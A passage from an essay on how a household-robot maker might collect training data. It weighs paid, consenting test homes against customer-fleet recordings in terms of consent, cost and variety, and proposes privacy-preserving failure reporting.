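A maker could avoid many of these problems by training only on recordings from households it pays. It could tell every adult in the household who will watch the recordings, arrange sessions when no visitors are expected and send staff to check the labels. It could also keep the raw data for investigations, because participants would have agreed to that. Payment alone does not protect participants, as the leaked pictures of iRobot's testers showed.

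Paid sessions also weaken the feedback loop. Customers stop asking for chores the robot does badly, but a maker can pay a household to have the robot attempt fitted sheets every day.

At $500 a month each, 100 homes would cost $600,000 a year. The main drawback is that they would provide less variety than a large fleet. If one home in 200 has a stairlift, there is a 61% chance that 100 homes picked at random include none, while a fleet of 10,000 would have about 50. The maker can deliberately recruit homes with stairlifts, but not homes with features it doesn't know about.

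Customers' robots could help find those gaps without uploading video by reporting how often they failed at each step of a chore. The maker could then recreate the common failures in paid homes. Sunday's claims about its in-house training suggest that this could work. But the maker could not tell from a count of failed attempts to open a drawer that damp had swollen the wood, so it would still need some owners to share a recording.
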